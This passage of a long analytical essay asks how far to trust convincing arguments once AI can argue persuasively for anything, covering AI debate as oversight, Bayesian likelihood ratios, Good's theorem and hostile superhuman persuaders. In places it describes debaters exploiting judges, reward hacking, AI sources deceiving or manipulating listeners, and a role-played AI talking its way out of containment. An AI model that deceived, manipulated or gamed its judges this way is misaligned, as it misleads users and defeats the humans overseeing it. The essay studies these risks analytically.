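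The manipulation techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The experiment was too small to show that any one technique worked. It also included only debates in which the technique swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an ordinary attempt at manipulation might have a smaller effect.

In Alexander's terms, these are symmetric weapons. Their effects might cancel out if both debaters used them, which Liu and colleagues didn't test. But a system trained to win debates would learn whatever tactics win, and jargon would take up time that debaters could use to present evidence.

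Results from debate training are just starting to appear. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that training with debate leads to less reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) than ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. They also cite work in which debate training improved a model's mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

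### Flaws that nobody can find

In the prime-number debate, Bob always knows which half of the range contains the lie, but in many real arguments he wouldn't. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither of them can tell which. Even if Bob knows the conclusion is false, the judge wants him to point to an error. If he picks a step at random, 99% of the time the judge will see him challenge a correct step, and Alice will win.

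The judge can't solve this by believing Bob's claim that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, sound argument. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after people in practice debates came up with obfuscated arguments on their own.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what Bob has to do. Alice, the "prover", breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the "estimator", gives each a probability. Alice must then pick one and say that his probability is too high or too low, and they debate that next. If neither of them can locate the flaw, Bob can say that each of the 100 steps is 99% likely to be right, and Alice can't show that any of these probabilities is wrong. Bob then wins, so hiding a flaw from everyone, including herself,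 no longer helps Alice.

This makes it harder to win with a sound argument if it is fragile. If 100 independent steps are each 99.9% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 90%. If each is 99% likely, it is about 37%. Few judges could tell a 99.9% step from a 99% one, so Alice can't rely on an argument that needs this precision. She needs one whose conclusion barely changes when the probabilities change a little, a property Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. For example, a programmer can use many overlapping tests to support the claim that her code works, so that doubt about any one test does little to weaken her case.

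They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win against any opponent, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with similar computing effort, whether or not the argument is stable. So the method may reject true claims whose only efficient proofs are unstable, but it shouldn't accept false ones. An early version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, and a July 2026 revision gives a corrected definition of stability. The theorem also assumes that human judgments of the small questions at the end are the right standard. The sceptical forecasters applied a rougher version of the same rule when they gave little weight to multi-step arguments about AI risk.

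### What the truth needs

The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis proposed in 1986 that someone who knows the right answer can demonstrate it to a group under four conditions. The group must share a way of judging answers, such as arithmetic, and must have enough information. Members who are wrong must know enough to recognise the right answer. The member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it. Research on debate suggests that the same conditions matter when two sides try to convince a judge.

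Being able to check a claim helps a judge only if the judge does the checking. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI model solved programming and logic problems, a second model, the critic, said whether each solution was right, and a weaker model judged. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge reported the critic's objections as if they were testimony and checked less than it did without a critic. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

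Checking can fail because the check is weak or because the person does it badly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* bases its guarantees on how often each happens. If a false claim passes a single check 30% of the time, for either reason, it will pass five independent checks only about 0.2% of the time. But if a careless person also fails a true claim in 10% of checks, the true claim will pass all five only 59% of the time. Having many checkable steps therefore protects against falsehoods, but the judge needs to recheck apparent failures before she rejects an argument.

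The two sides must also be roughly equal in skill. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 court cases on which appeal judges had disagreed. Four AI advocates of varying ability argued the cases before 20 AI judges, swapping sides so that the merits of the cases favoured none of them. The strongest advocate still beat the weakest between 63% and over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. These cases had no agreed right answers, so the experiment can't show how often the truth lost. A judge that was hard to sway wasn't necessarily a good one either, since it may have been unable to tell strong arguments from weak ones.

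The length of a debate seems to matter less when the judge can check an objection directly. Elasky and colleagues found that one round of criticism brought almost all the benefit and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. When judges depended on quotations from a story they hadn't read, the longer debates worked and the very short ones didn't, although the experiments differed in other ways too.

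Judges sometimes know when a debate hasn't settled the question. Carro and colleagues found that judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% were that confident. The rest were right about 56% of the time, not much better than chance.

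## What is a convincing argument worth once AI can produce one for anything?

Someone who reads an article or asks a chatbot a question usually hears only one side. If she finds it convincing, she has to decide how far to change her mind. Meeting a convincing argument for a claim is an observation, like seeing a blue stamp on a box. How far it should move her depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely she would be to meet such an argument if the claim were true as if it were false.

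Suppose she is 20% sure of a claim, and true claims get a convincing case 95% of the time. In 1,000 such claims, 200 are true, and 190 of those get a convincing case. If 10% of the 800 false claims also get one, that adds 80, so 190 of the 270 claims with a convincing case are true, or about 70%. The table shows how this share falls as convincing cases for false claims become more common.

| False claims that get a convincing case | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a convincing case | Belief if no convincing case turns up |
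|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 1.06 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

In the last row, she learns almost nothing from a convincing case. She would need about 42 independent cases to move her belief as far as one did in the first row, and cases written by the same AI system aren't independent. She would learn more if nobody could produce a convincing case, which would lower her belief from 0.20 to 0.11.

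AI can move a listener down this table even if it is no more persuasive than a good human writer. A convincing case for a falsehood used to take days of work, so most falsehoods never got one. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that leading models are more persuasive than champion debaters in text conversations. Jones and colleagues found that AI advisers succeeded 81% of the time with right answers and 71% with wrong ones. Those rates give a likelihood ratio of 1.14, which would take our listener from 0.20 to 0.22.

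### Epistemic learned helplessness

Scott Alexander's experience belongs near the bottom of the table, though it didn't involve AI. In his Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a pseudohistory of the ancient world, which seemed obviously correct to him. Then he read the rebuttals, which were so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been so dumb. The rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him that Velikovsky was right after all, and this went on for several more rounds.

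He escaped by reading other cranks. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, and all of them seemed to prove theories that couldn't be true together. Noah's Flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years learning enough to judge for himself, so he decided to believe the archaeology professors. If someone now offers him a good argument that historians are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense and refuse to change his mind. He calls this the correct Bayesian response, because if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way".

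Reading the other cranks was a good way to estimate the first column of the table. If four incompatible theories convince a reader, at least three false ones have convinced him. The sample is biased, since widely read cranks are probably more persuasive than most. But the next such book to reach him will have passed through the same filter, so the sample is the right one for deciding how to treat that book.

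Alexander trusts his own reasoning in most cases and applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks less educated people should use it much more widely, because any politician or swindler could argue them into anything. They defend themselves by rejecting whatever sounds weird, but he points out that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird. The policy therefore preserves whatever a person already believes, true or false. Alexander is glad that some people never adopt it. They are more likely to fall for Velikovsky or homeopathy, but they are the only ones who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

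### Weak evidence or no evidence

Alexander's claim about Bayesian reasoning holds if false arguments are exactly as convincing as true ones, but they rarely are. An arguer with ordinary resources can't make a convincing case for many false claims, so a convincing case from him is at least weak evidence for the claim. On this view, someone who finds falsehoods as convincing as truths should improve her standards for judging arguments.

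A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the essay wrote that Alexander's principle was true but "just a restatement of your ignorance of a topic". That is fair, because an archaeologist who reads Velikovsky will spot mistakes that Alexander missed, so the same book has a different likelihood ratio for each of them. Another commenter distinguished understanding an argument from being unable to answer it. A person who accepts every argument she can't answer can be misled by anyone who knows more about the subject than she does.

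Cranks often know more about their subject than the people they argue with. One participant in the discussion admitted that he had never looked up the evidence for plate tectonics. He would probably lose an argument to someone who believes the Earth is shrinking, because that person would have studied the evidence in order to attack it. Unpopular views are also filtered before we hear of them, because hardly any sensible people will hold one that has no good arguments. The ones we meet therefore tend to have impressive arguments, whether or not the views are true.

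AI has made this problem easier to solve. Anyone who meets a shrinking-Earth theorist can now get the case for plate tectonics in seconds. The convincing case for the orthodox view always existed, but most people had no reason to learn it.

### Losing the support for a belief

The philosopher Ari Deller (2026) predicts in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and finds it plausible, given difficulties in training, that such systems won't be reliably truthful. Deller argues that highly persuasive AI arguments would then be so common that they would undermine our justification for beliefs we form through argument. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat, which means losing the justification for a belief by learning that its source is unreliable, without learning that the belief is false. For example, if you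 learn that a red lamp is shining on a wall that looks red, the wall may still be red, but its appearance no longer gives you a reason to think so.

The first table shows this in numbers. A reader who thinks only 10% of false claims get a convincing case will raise her probability that a claim is true from 0.20 to 0.70 after reading one. If she then learns that the case came from a system that can write one for 90% of false claims, she should drop to 0.21. She shouldn't go below 0.20, because she has learned nothing against the claim.

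Human-written arguments can lose their force too. Suppose that careful human writers handle half of the claims she meets, with the success rates in the first row, and AI handles the other half, with the rates in the last row. If she can't tell who wrote a case, she has to average the rates. False claims then get a convincing case 50% of the time, so her confidence should rise only to 0.32, whoever the writer was. A human's sound argument will therefore move her much less than it should, much as buyers undervalue an honest seller's product when he can't prove its quality.

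Persuasiveness alone wouldn't do this damage. If a system could write a convincing case for 99.9% of true claims but only 10% of false ones, its arguments would have a likelihood ratio of about 10, slightly better than before. Deller's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the second prediction, that the systems won't be reliably truthful.

The psychologist Tom Stafford is more optimistic in *Language models are persuasive*. He points to experiments in which AI changed people's political views, and says that evidence and argument were crucial to the effect, which he considers good news for human rationality. It is certainly better than if flattery had changed their views. But evidence doesn't have to be real to persuade people, as the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues showed.

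Deller also expects such systems to encourage motivated reasoning, in which people look for reasons to believe what they want to believe. Yudkowsky's driver with the squealing brakes had to think of his own excuses for not repairing them, but a chatbot could give him ten better ones in a few seconds.

Experts may have the most to lose. When a specialist finds an argument in her own field convincing, that is usually good evidence that it is right, and new ideas spread through a science because specialists act on such evidence. If AI could easily convince them of falsehoods, they would have reason to treat arguments in their own fields as Alexander treats arguments about ancient history, and they would then ignore real discoveries too. That loss might not matter if AI knew more than any specialist by then, but people would still need some way of telling when it was right.

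### Who supplies the arguments

McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids*, doesn't think it is irrational to be persuaded by AI. If a chatbot gives someone good arguments for lower taxes and she becomes less confident that the rich should pay more, she is responding to new evidence. Humans also lie and make mistakes, so the fact that a machine produced an argument isn't enough reason to trust it less. McKenna deliberately considers a favourable case, in which the chatbot gives genuine reasons for conclusions its owners endorse.

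Even in that case, the reader has to ask why the chatbot argued for lower taxes. If its owners chose the conclusion, and it would have argued just as well for higher taxes, she is in the same position as the buyer at the diamond auction. McKenna treats this as a separate problem and compares AI to the Sophists, the teachers of rhetoric in ancient Greece. Like them, it is an "arguer for hire" that will make a case without endorsing the conclusion.

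McKenna worries most about who controls the supply of arguments. Nobody can think of every argument on a question, so we depend on other people for them, through conversation, newspapers, universities and think tanks. McKenna calls this the "marketplace of arguments" and says it should ideally give us a representative sample of the arguments on each side. AI can add huge numbers of arguments to this market within minutes, and only a few companies can afford to build the leading models. Those companies could therefore determine the balance of arguments that everyone else sees, even if they mean well.

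Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side of a question, and a popular chatbot usually brings up eight from one side and two from the other. A user could check all ten arguments it gives her and find nothing wrong. If she then treats them as a fair sample, as many participants did in the experiments on selection neglect, she will think the question is much more one-sided than it is.

McKenna relied on early studies in which AI was roughly as persuasive as people, and doubted that it would ever be much more persuasive, because people are wary of being misled. Later experiments have weakened that prediction, at least for text conversations. McKenna's argument about control still holds, since it depends on quantity and on who owns the models. But the companies may have less control than McKenna suggests. In the experiments on British political issues, researchers made openly available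 models more persuasive using their own methods, and a political campaign could do the same.

Rules about the fair use of persuasive AI might not settle disputes, because people would disagree about whether a company had followed them. McKenna gives the example of a health agency that uses a chatbot to recommend a new vaccine. People who think the vaccine is safe will see a public service, while those who don't will see propaganda and grow more suspicious of the technology.

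Wei Dai, who has written about AI and philosophy on LessWrong, described a different danger. He imagined systems into which anyone could enter a conclusion and a target audience and get the most convincing arguments for that audience. He feared that people could then no longer join any discussion without risking the loss of their values. If everyone had such a system, no company would dominate the market, so McKenna's problem would shrink. But every argument would be selected to exploit its audience's particular blind spots. Many people may already feel that they live in such a world, and this may be why they pay more attention to whether a speaker seems friendly than to what the speaker says.

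### What a listener can still check

The figure of 0.21 is for a listener who knows only that an argument convinced her. She can usually find out more.

If someone claims that 8,633 isn't a prime number and offers 89 × 97 as proof, anyone can check by multiplying the two numbers. It doesn't matter who found them or how many others that person tried, because two whole numbers above 1 never multiply to a prime. Formal proofs allow the same kind of check for much harder claims. Each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a computer program can check the whole proof, however long it is and however untrustworthy its author. People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they think it means.

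Facts that she can look up are also useful. Suppose that 95% of the factual claims in a typical case for a true conclusion are accurate, but only 60% in a case for a false one, which is roughly how accurate Claude Opus 4.6 was when it argued for conspiracy theories. If she checks five claims at random, all five will be accurate about 77% of the time if the conclusion is true and 8% of the time if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. Finding all five accurate would raise her probability from 0.21 to 0.72, slightly higher than a convincing case alone raised it in the first row of the table.

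The checks would do little against an arguer who sticks to the truth. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, about 6% of its claims in favour of the theories were false. Five claims from such a case would all pass about 73% of the time, so the checks would raise her belief only to 0.22. Checking the claims also won't show her what the arguer left out.

For that, she can ask for the opposing case. AI makes this easy, and the same system can put equal effort into both sides. Comparing the two cases can tell her more than either would alone. In the soundness-plus-error model, suppose both sides get equal effort and she finds the case for a claim stronger than the case against it. Her probability that the claim is true would rise from 0.20 to 0.77 if her errors varied as much as soundness, but only to 0.26 if they varied three times as much. So the comparison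 works best for people who are already fairly good judges. She should also avoid revealing which answer she prefers, since chatbots tend to agree with their users.

She could also measure how easily she is fooled, as Alexander did by accident. An AI system could argue for a mix of right and wrong answers in some field without telling her which were which, and she could look up the answers after judging each argument. If arguments for wrong answers convinced her nearly as often as arguments for right ones, she should ignore how convincing she finds arguments in that field. One participant in the LessWrong discussion wanted people to test their judgment similarly, by predicting something hidden and then checking.

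### Questions with nothing to look up

These methods work much less well in philosophy and ethics. A reader can check that a conclusion follows from its premises, but often her only reason to accept the premises is that they seem right, and a skilled persuader is good at making things seem right. If the conclusion is repugnant, she can decide that one of the premises must be false. There is no agreed way to tell whether she should do that or accept the conclusion.

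Alexander's examples of such arguments include the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which suggests that we may be living in a computer simulation, and Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger demands money and promises a reward so enormous that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify paying. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against either, and has never met anyone who fully accepts them and lives accordingly. Even the cleverest people he knows, then, practise some learned helplessness about philosophy, and he calls their reluctance to act on these arguments commendable.

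A reader can't measure how often false philosophical arguments convince her, because she has no list of answers to check her judgments against. Developers have the same problem. They can improve an AI system's programming by running its programs to see whether they work, but the obvious way to improve its moral philosophy is to have philosophers rate its arguments, which selects for whatever convinces philosophers. Asking for the opposing case also helps less, because both cases will probably be good and the reader's preference between them may reflect only the intuitions she began with.

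She can still ask whether the same reasoning would prove something she knows to be false, as Yudkowsky's argument about squares would have done for rhombuses. She can also ask whether a premise conflicts with other judgments she is more certain of. These tests catch some bad arguments, but one that passes may still be wrong. Dai was worried about people's values, and questions about values are among those where a listener has the least to check an argument against.

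### Old beliefs, and doubts about the doubt

An argument that convinced someone in 2010 is as good evidence now as it was then. AI can now write a convincing case for the opposite view, but that doesn't change how often people in 2010 wrote convincing cases for falsehoods. Many old beliefs have also gained other support. An engineer who accepted a theory because of an argument, and has since used the theory to build bridges, no longer needs the argument.

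AI could still give her reason to doubt an old belief by showing her how poor her judgment is. If it easily convinces her of falsehoods on a subject, she was probably always easy to convince about it. She should lose less confidence in the old belief than in new arguments, because human arguers couldn't search as widely for her blind spots. An old belief is also at risk if she has forgotten the reasons for it and looks them up again, because she may find new arguments that she can't tell from the old ones.

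Much of the argument for the sceptical conclusion can be checked without relying on how convincing it sounds. Anyone can redo the arithmetic in the table, and experiments can test how often AI convinces people of falsehoods. These checks help answer the objection that if convincing arguments are now worth little, perhaps this one is too, and we can go back to trusting the others. The philosophical part is more vulnerable to this objection, because AI could probably write an impressive paper arguing either side of whether the spread of unreliable arguments really removes our justification for believing a sound one.

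But the reader shouldn't ignore the sceptics just because they are probably wrong. Suppose she thinks there is a 25% chance that they are right and false claims now get a convincing case 90% of the time, and a 75% chance that the rate is still 10%. The average is 30%, so a convincing case should raise her probability for a claim from 0.20 to 0.44. It should raise it to 0.70 only if she is sure that the sceptics are wrong.

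## Should we listen to a persuader who may be hostile and far more skilled than we are?

A well-known theorem seems to count against refusing to hear a persuader who is much cleverer than we are and may be hostile. Refusing looks safe if we doubt our ability to judge the arguments. But in 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person facing a decision can't expect to do worse by first learning something relevant, if learning it is free. Frank Ramsey had reached the same result in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

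### Why free evidence never hurts an ideal listener

Someone who learns something before choosing can pick a different action for each thing she might learn. She can also ignore the news and do what she would have done anyway, so her best response to each piece of news is at least as good as ignoring it. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare her to a government that wants to maximize national income. If it can choose the best tax system for each state separately, total income can't be lower than under a single national system.

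They also use the example of a racing tip. Suppose a bet on a horse wins or loses £1, and she gives the horse a 40% chance, so she wouldn't bet. A tipster forecasts a win half the time. If she thinks the horse's chance is 60% when he forecasts a win and 20% when he forecasts a loss, she should bet only when he forecasts a win, and she expects to gain 10p on average. If she thinks he lies, and the two percentages are reversed, she should bet only when he forecasts a loss, and she again expects to gain 10p on average. If she thinks his forecasts are uninformative, she ignores them and loses nothing. By this reasoning, she should listen even to an enemy.

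*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extended the result to people whose probabilities change without their becoming certain of anything new. A listener therefore can't dismiss the result just because conversations rarely leave her certain.

### When listening can hurt

The theorem assumes that she will update correctly and knows that she will. Suppose the tipster's forecasts are worthless, so the horse's chance is 40% whatever he says, but she can't help believing it is 60% when he forecasts a win. She then bets half the time and loses 20p per bet on average. If she knows this about herself, she should avoid hearing his forecasts. Ahmed and Salow cite the economist John Geanakoplos, who showed in 1989 that the theorem can fail for people who take signals at face value, forget things or indulge in wishful thinking.

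Ahmed and Salow argue that it can fail even for someone with none of these faults. An unmarked clock has one hand, which may point in any of 60 directions, and she can judge its position only to within one place. If it points to 53, she can tell only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she becomes 67% confident that the number is even, although it is odd. Wherever the hand points, she becomes 67% confident in the wrong answer. If someone offers her bets on "odd" and "even" that cost 60 cents and pay $1, she will always buy the losing one after looking, so she does better not to look.

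The example works only if she can't tell exactly what her evidence is, since otherwise she could work out the middle position. Philosophers dispute whether that is possible, as Ahmed and Salow acknowledge. But something like this uncertainty seems common in long conversations, where people often can't say which remark changed their mind. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false".

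Good's proof also leaves out the time that listening takes, which the listener could spend on a better source. And it assumes that observing doesn't affect the events on which her success depends. In a conversation it may, because her replies show the persuader which arguments work on her. If persuaders know that she listens to everyone, more of them will try to persuade her.

### An honest source or a hostile one

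If she expects to update well, how much should a convincing argument from a possibly hostile source move her? In a simple model, with probability h, the source is honest and argues for a claim X only if X is true. Otherwise it is hostile, argues for X whether or not X is true, and is so skilled that its case always sounds convincing.

If X is true, she hears a convincing argument whether or not the source is hostile. If X is false, she hears one only if the source is hostile, which has probability 1 − h. The likelihood ratio in favor of X is therefore 1/(1 − h).

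| Chance that the source is honest | Belief in a claim that started at 1% | Belief in a claim that started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 0.91 | 0.999 |

The formula doesn't include the quality of the argument, so her conclusion depends almost entirely on how much she trusts the source. A source that is 90% likely to be honest is good enough for an ordinary claim, but not for one she thought 99% likely to be false.

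The argument should also lower her trust in the source. In 1,000 cases with h at 90% and X starting at 1%, 900 sources are honest and 9 of them argue for X. All 100 hostile sources argue for it. Only 9 of the 109 sources arguing for X are honest, so her trust should fall from 90% to about 8%. She shouldn't conclude that X is true because the source is usually reliable, since honest sources would seldom argue for something so unlikely.

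A less skilled enemy would do less harm. If hostile sources could make a convincing case for only one false claim in ten, a source that was 90% likely to be honest would raise her probability for the same claim from 1% to 50%, because her own judgment would filter out most of the lies. Against a superhuman persuader, one that changes minds more effectively than the most skilled humans, she loses that filter and has only h to go on.

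The model also shows that listening can harm her if she can't stop a convincing argument from raising her belief too far. Suppose she gains one unit by acting on X if it is true and loses one if it is false. With h at 90%, a listener who updates correctly never acts, so listening neither helps nor harms her. A listener who believes every convincing argument acts in 109 cases out of 1,000 and is wrong in 99 of them. She would do better not to listen unless h were at least about 99%.

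Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, modelled a case in which a person is sure that the source has aims of its own. An AI system knows the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions and wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible, while she wants to guess correctly. The AI chooses whatever way of releasing information suits it best. They proved that her score will be at most 1.5 times what she would have got on her own. In one six-question example it is about 1.26 times as high, and if the answers are unrelated to one another, she gains nothing.

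Even that limited gain depends on the AI committing to a disclosure policy before it learns the answers. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) points out that chatbots usually speak after seeing the relevant facts and can't bind themselves to a policy that outsiders could verify, so it uses Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. In that model, if the true value lies between 0 and 1 and an adviser wants the listener's estimate to be 0.01 too high, he can credibly say which of seven ranges the value falls in. If he wants it to be at least 0.25 too high, his words carry no information.

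### Fixing the rule before the conversation

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, studied a listener who decides in advance what will persuade her. One of their examples can be applied to an employer considering a candidate who has held two jobs. His performance in each job has a score that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and she wants to hire him if the scores add up to at least 1. He knows both scores, but she has time to check only one.

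If she ignores what he says, the best she can do is pick one job and hire him if its score is at least 1/2, and she will be wrong a quarter of the time. Letting him choose which job she checks doesn't help if the bar stays at 1/2, because he will show her the better one, and she will hire people with scores of 0.6 and 0.1. But if she raises the bar to 2/3 to allow for his choosing the evidence, she is wrong only one time in six. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that no other rule does better.

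The rule turns away some people who deserve the job, such as someone who scores 0.6 on both. But it makes an applicant's eloquence irrelevant, because all he can do is point to his better score.

A listener can sometimes make fewer mistakes if the persuader can't predict what she will check. Suppose his request is justified if at least two of three facts about him are true, each is independently true half the time, and she can check only one. If she asks him to name two true facts, checks one of them at random and grants the request if it is true, she makes a mistake 19% of the time. The best rule without a random choice is wrong 25% of the time.

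A rule like this protects the listener only if she keeps to it after the speaker has made his case. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example would gain by insisting on 90% certainty, but she couldn't credibly promise to. Glazer and Rubinstein showed that in their model, if the number of possible cases is finite, the listener has a best rule that she would be willing to follow even without committing to it, provided the speaker responds in a particular way that is optimal for him. They added that a listener might also keep to her rule to protect her reputation.

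Listeners without such a rule can arrange to lose something if they give in. *Resisting Persuasion* (Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris, 2017) describes a politician who must decide whether to keep an industry's tax break, which is right only if the companies would otherwise move abroad. She thinks there is a 30% chance that they would. The industry's lobbyists commission an analysis whose result they must report truthfully. She is in the same position as the judge, so in 100 such cases she keeps the tax break in 60 and makes the right decision in 70.

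Suppose she publicly promises to end the tax break, and breaking the promise would hurt her half as much as making a wrong decision. The lobbyists then need an analysis that makes her 75% sure that keeping the tax break is right. She keeps it in 40 cases and makes the right decision in 90. The public is better off, but she is not, because the 40 broken promises hurt her as much as 20 wrong decisions.

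She does better if the lobbyists don't know whether she will be penalised for giving in. Suppose she asks for legal advice that will arrive before she decides. It has a 50% chance of opposing the tax break, and defying it would hurt her 80% as much as a wrong decision. An analysis that made her 50% sure the tax break was right would work only if the advice was favourable, so it would succeed in 30 cases out of 100. One that makes her 90% sure works whatever the advice and succeeds in about 33, so the lobbyists choose it. She then decides correctly in about 97 cases. Defying the advice hurts her as much as about 13 wrong decisions would. That leaves her with the equivalent of about 84 correct decisions, compared with 70 before. The published version by Tsakas and colleagues also concludes that a random penalty can help her but a certain one can't.

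These results assume that the persuader knows about her commitment and can't falsify the analysis. A hostile system that could falsify it would forge a result that made her 90% sure.

### What each policy protects

A listener who can't judge the arguments herself still has several ways to limit the damage.

| Policy | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Not listening | Beliefs and decisions, from sources she can recognise | Everything true that the source would have told her |
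| Listening but not acting | Decisions, while her resolve holds | Any benefit from acting on good advice |
| Accepting only claims she can check | Beliefs, from invented evidence | Help with values and long-range forecasts, and protection from omissions |
| Fixing in advance what would change her mind | Decisions, from eloquence | Good cases that fail the test she chose |
| Hearing an opposing advocate | Beliefs, from omissions | Time, and little protection if the advocates are unequal or share an aim |
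| Delay and consultation | Decisions, from pressure and passing enthusiasm | Opportunities that don't wait |
| Relying on a track record | Beliefs, from incompetent or impatient sources | Exposure to a patient enemy, and new sources with no record |

Epistemic learned helplessness is a form of listening without acting. If a listener is certain that nothing she hears will affect what she does, listening has no value for her decisions and she could save the time. If she isn't certain, the persuader may be able to change what she does. In role-playing games where one player, acting as an AI, tries to talk another into releasing it, people who had resolved to refuse have sometimes given in.

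Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of a persuader's effect fades within months, so it helps to delay a decision. But sound arguments fade from memory too, so the listener should write down the reasons and look at them again later.

A second opinion is less useful if the persuader knows what it will be. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) considers advisers whose clients will also ask a chatbot, and points out that a widely available chatbot's answer is often easy to predict. If a client averages the two figures she gets, and the adviser knows the chatbot's will be 40, he can bring her to 70 by telling her 100. An honest adviser might do this to correct a chatbot he knows is wrong, but a dishonest one can do it just as easily. The client is better protected if the adviser can't guess whom she will consult.

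A good track record is useful to the extent that a hostile source would have been unlikely to build one. Suppose a listener starts out 50% sure that a source is honest, and it gives ten good answers. If a hostile source would give a good answer 80% of the time, her trust should rise to about 90%. If a hostile source would do so 99% of the time, because it is waiting for something bigger, her trust should rise only to about 53%. In the economist Joel Sobel's model of this problem, people whose motives are uncertain benefit from building a reputation for reliability, and in some situations they benefit from exploiting it. A listener can make exploiting it less attractive by never letting a single decision be worth much more to the source than her future trust.

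She can also limit how many decisions a source may affect. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider someone who lets an AI recommend which patients to treat, without knowing whether it is trying to help or harm. She knows that 40 of 100 patients need the treatment, but not which ones. Each correct treatment is worth 1 and each mistaken one −1. She gives the AI a fact that divides the patients into groups of 40 and 60, and it tells her how many in each group need treatment. At best, it correctly reports that everyone in the smaller group does. At worst, it says that 40 people in the larger group do, and she treats all 60 when none of them need it. Both reports match the total she knew, so checking the total doesn't expose the lie.

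She could instead give the AI a fact that singles out only 19 patients. At best she then treats 19 people who need it, and at worst 19 who don't. The AI can't trick her into treating the other 81, because it can't claim that more than 40 of them, less than half, need treatment. If she weights the best and worst outcomes by the chance that the AI is on her side, she should ignore the AI when that chance is below one half, use the group of 19 when it is between one half and about two-thirds, and use the full division above that. Fudenberg and Liang find that, as someone grows more worried about the AI, the first groups of patients for which she should stop relying on it are those where she already has a good idea whether treatment works.

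### What the rules on manipulation cover

Laws and company policies may spare the listener some of this work. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that gave an accurate but one-sided case for lower taxes would probably not fall under it. A voluntary EU code of practice from July 2025 lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess.

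Developers have taken different approaches in their safety frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks, and said it would address persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, covering models that could cause severe harm by substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. These measures do little about people who run openly available models on their own computers.

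### A persuader who means well

A system could be entirely honest and still be wrong. Suppose h is 100%, but in 5% of cases where X is false, the system sincerely concludes that X is true and argues for it convincingly. The likelihood ratio is then 20, and a claim that started at 1% should rise only to 17%. She could estimate this error rate from how earlier answers turned out in medicine or engineering, but not in moral philosophy. The system's good intentions may also make her less careful.

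The consequences could be hard to reverse. If most people rely on one system, they will all pick up its mistakes, and consulting a neighbour won't reveal them. They might rebuild laws and institutions around a false ethical theory, then use the same system to teach that theory to their children.

One proposed remedy is to train systems on questions with known answers and penalise them when they convince a judge of something false. The hope is that they would become better at being right than at being persuasive, and that this would carry over to questions without known answers. Nobody knows whether this would happen, and the systems might learn to avoid persuasive mistakes only on questions where somebody can catch them.

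Another proposal is to work out what makes philosophical reasoning correct before relying on AI for it, and then build systems that help people notice their own errors. Critics reply that many people would judge any such theory by whether it threatened their existing beliefs, and that there may be no satisfactory theory. Supporters answer that people might not see a good theory's unwelcome consequences until after they had accepted it. That would make agreement easier, but a clever arguer might win agreement the same way.

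### Sealing beliefs off

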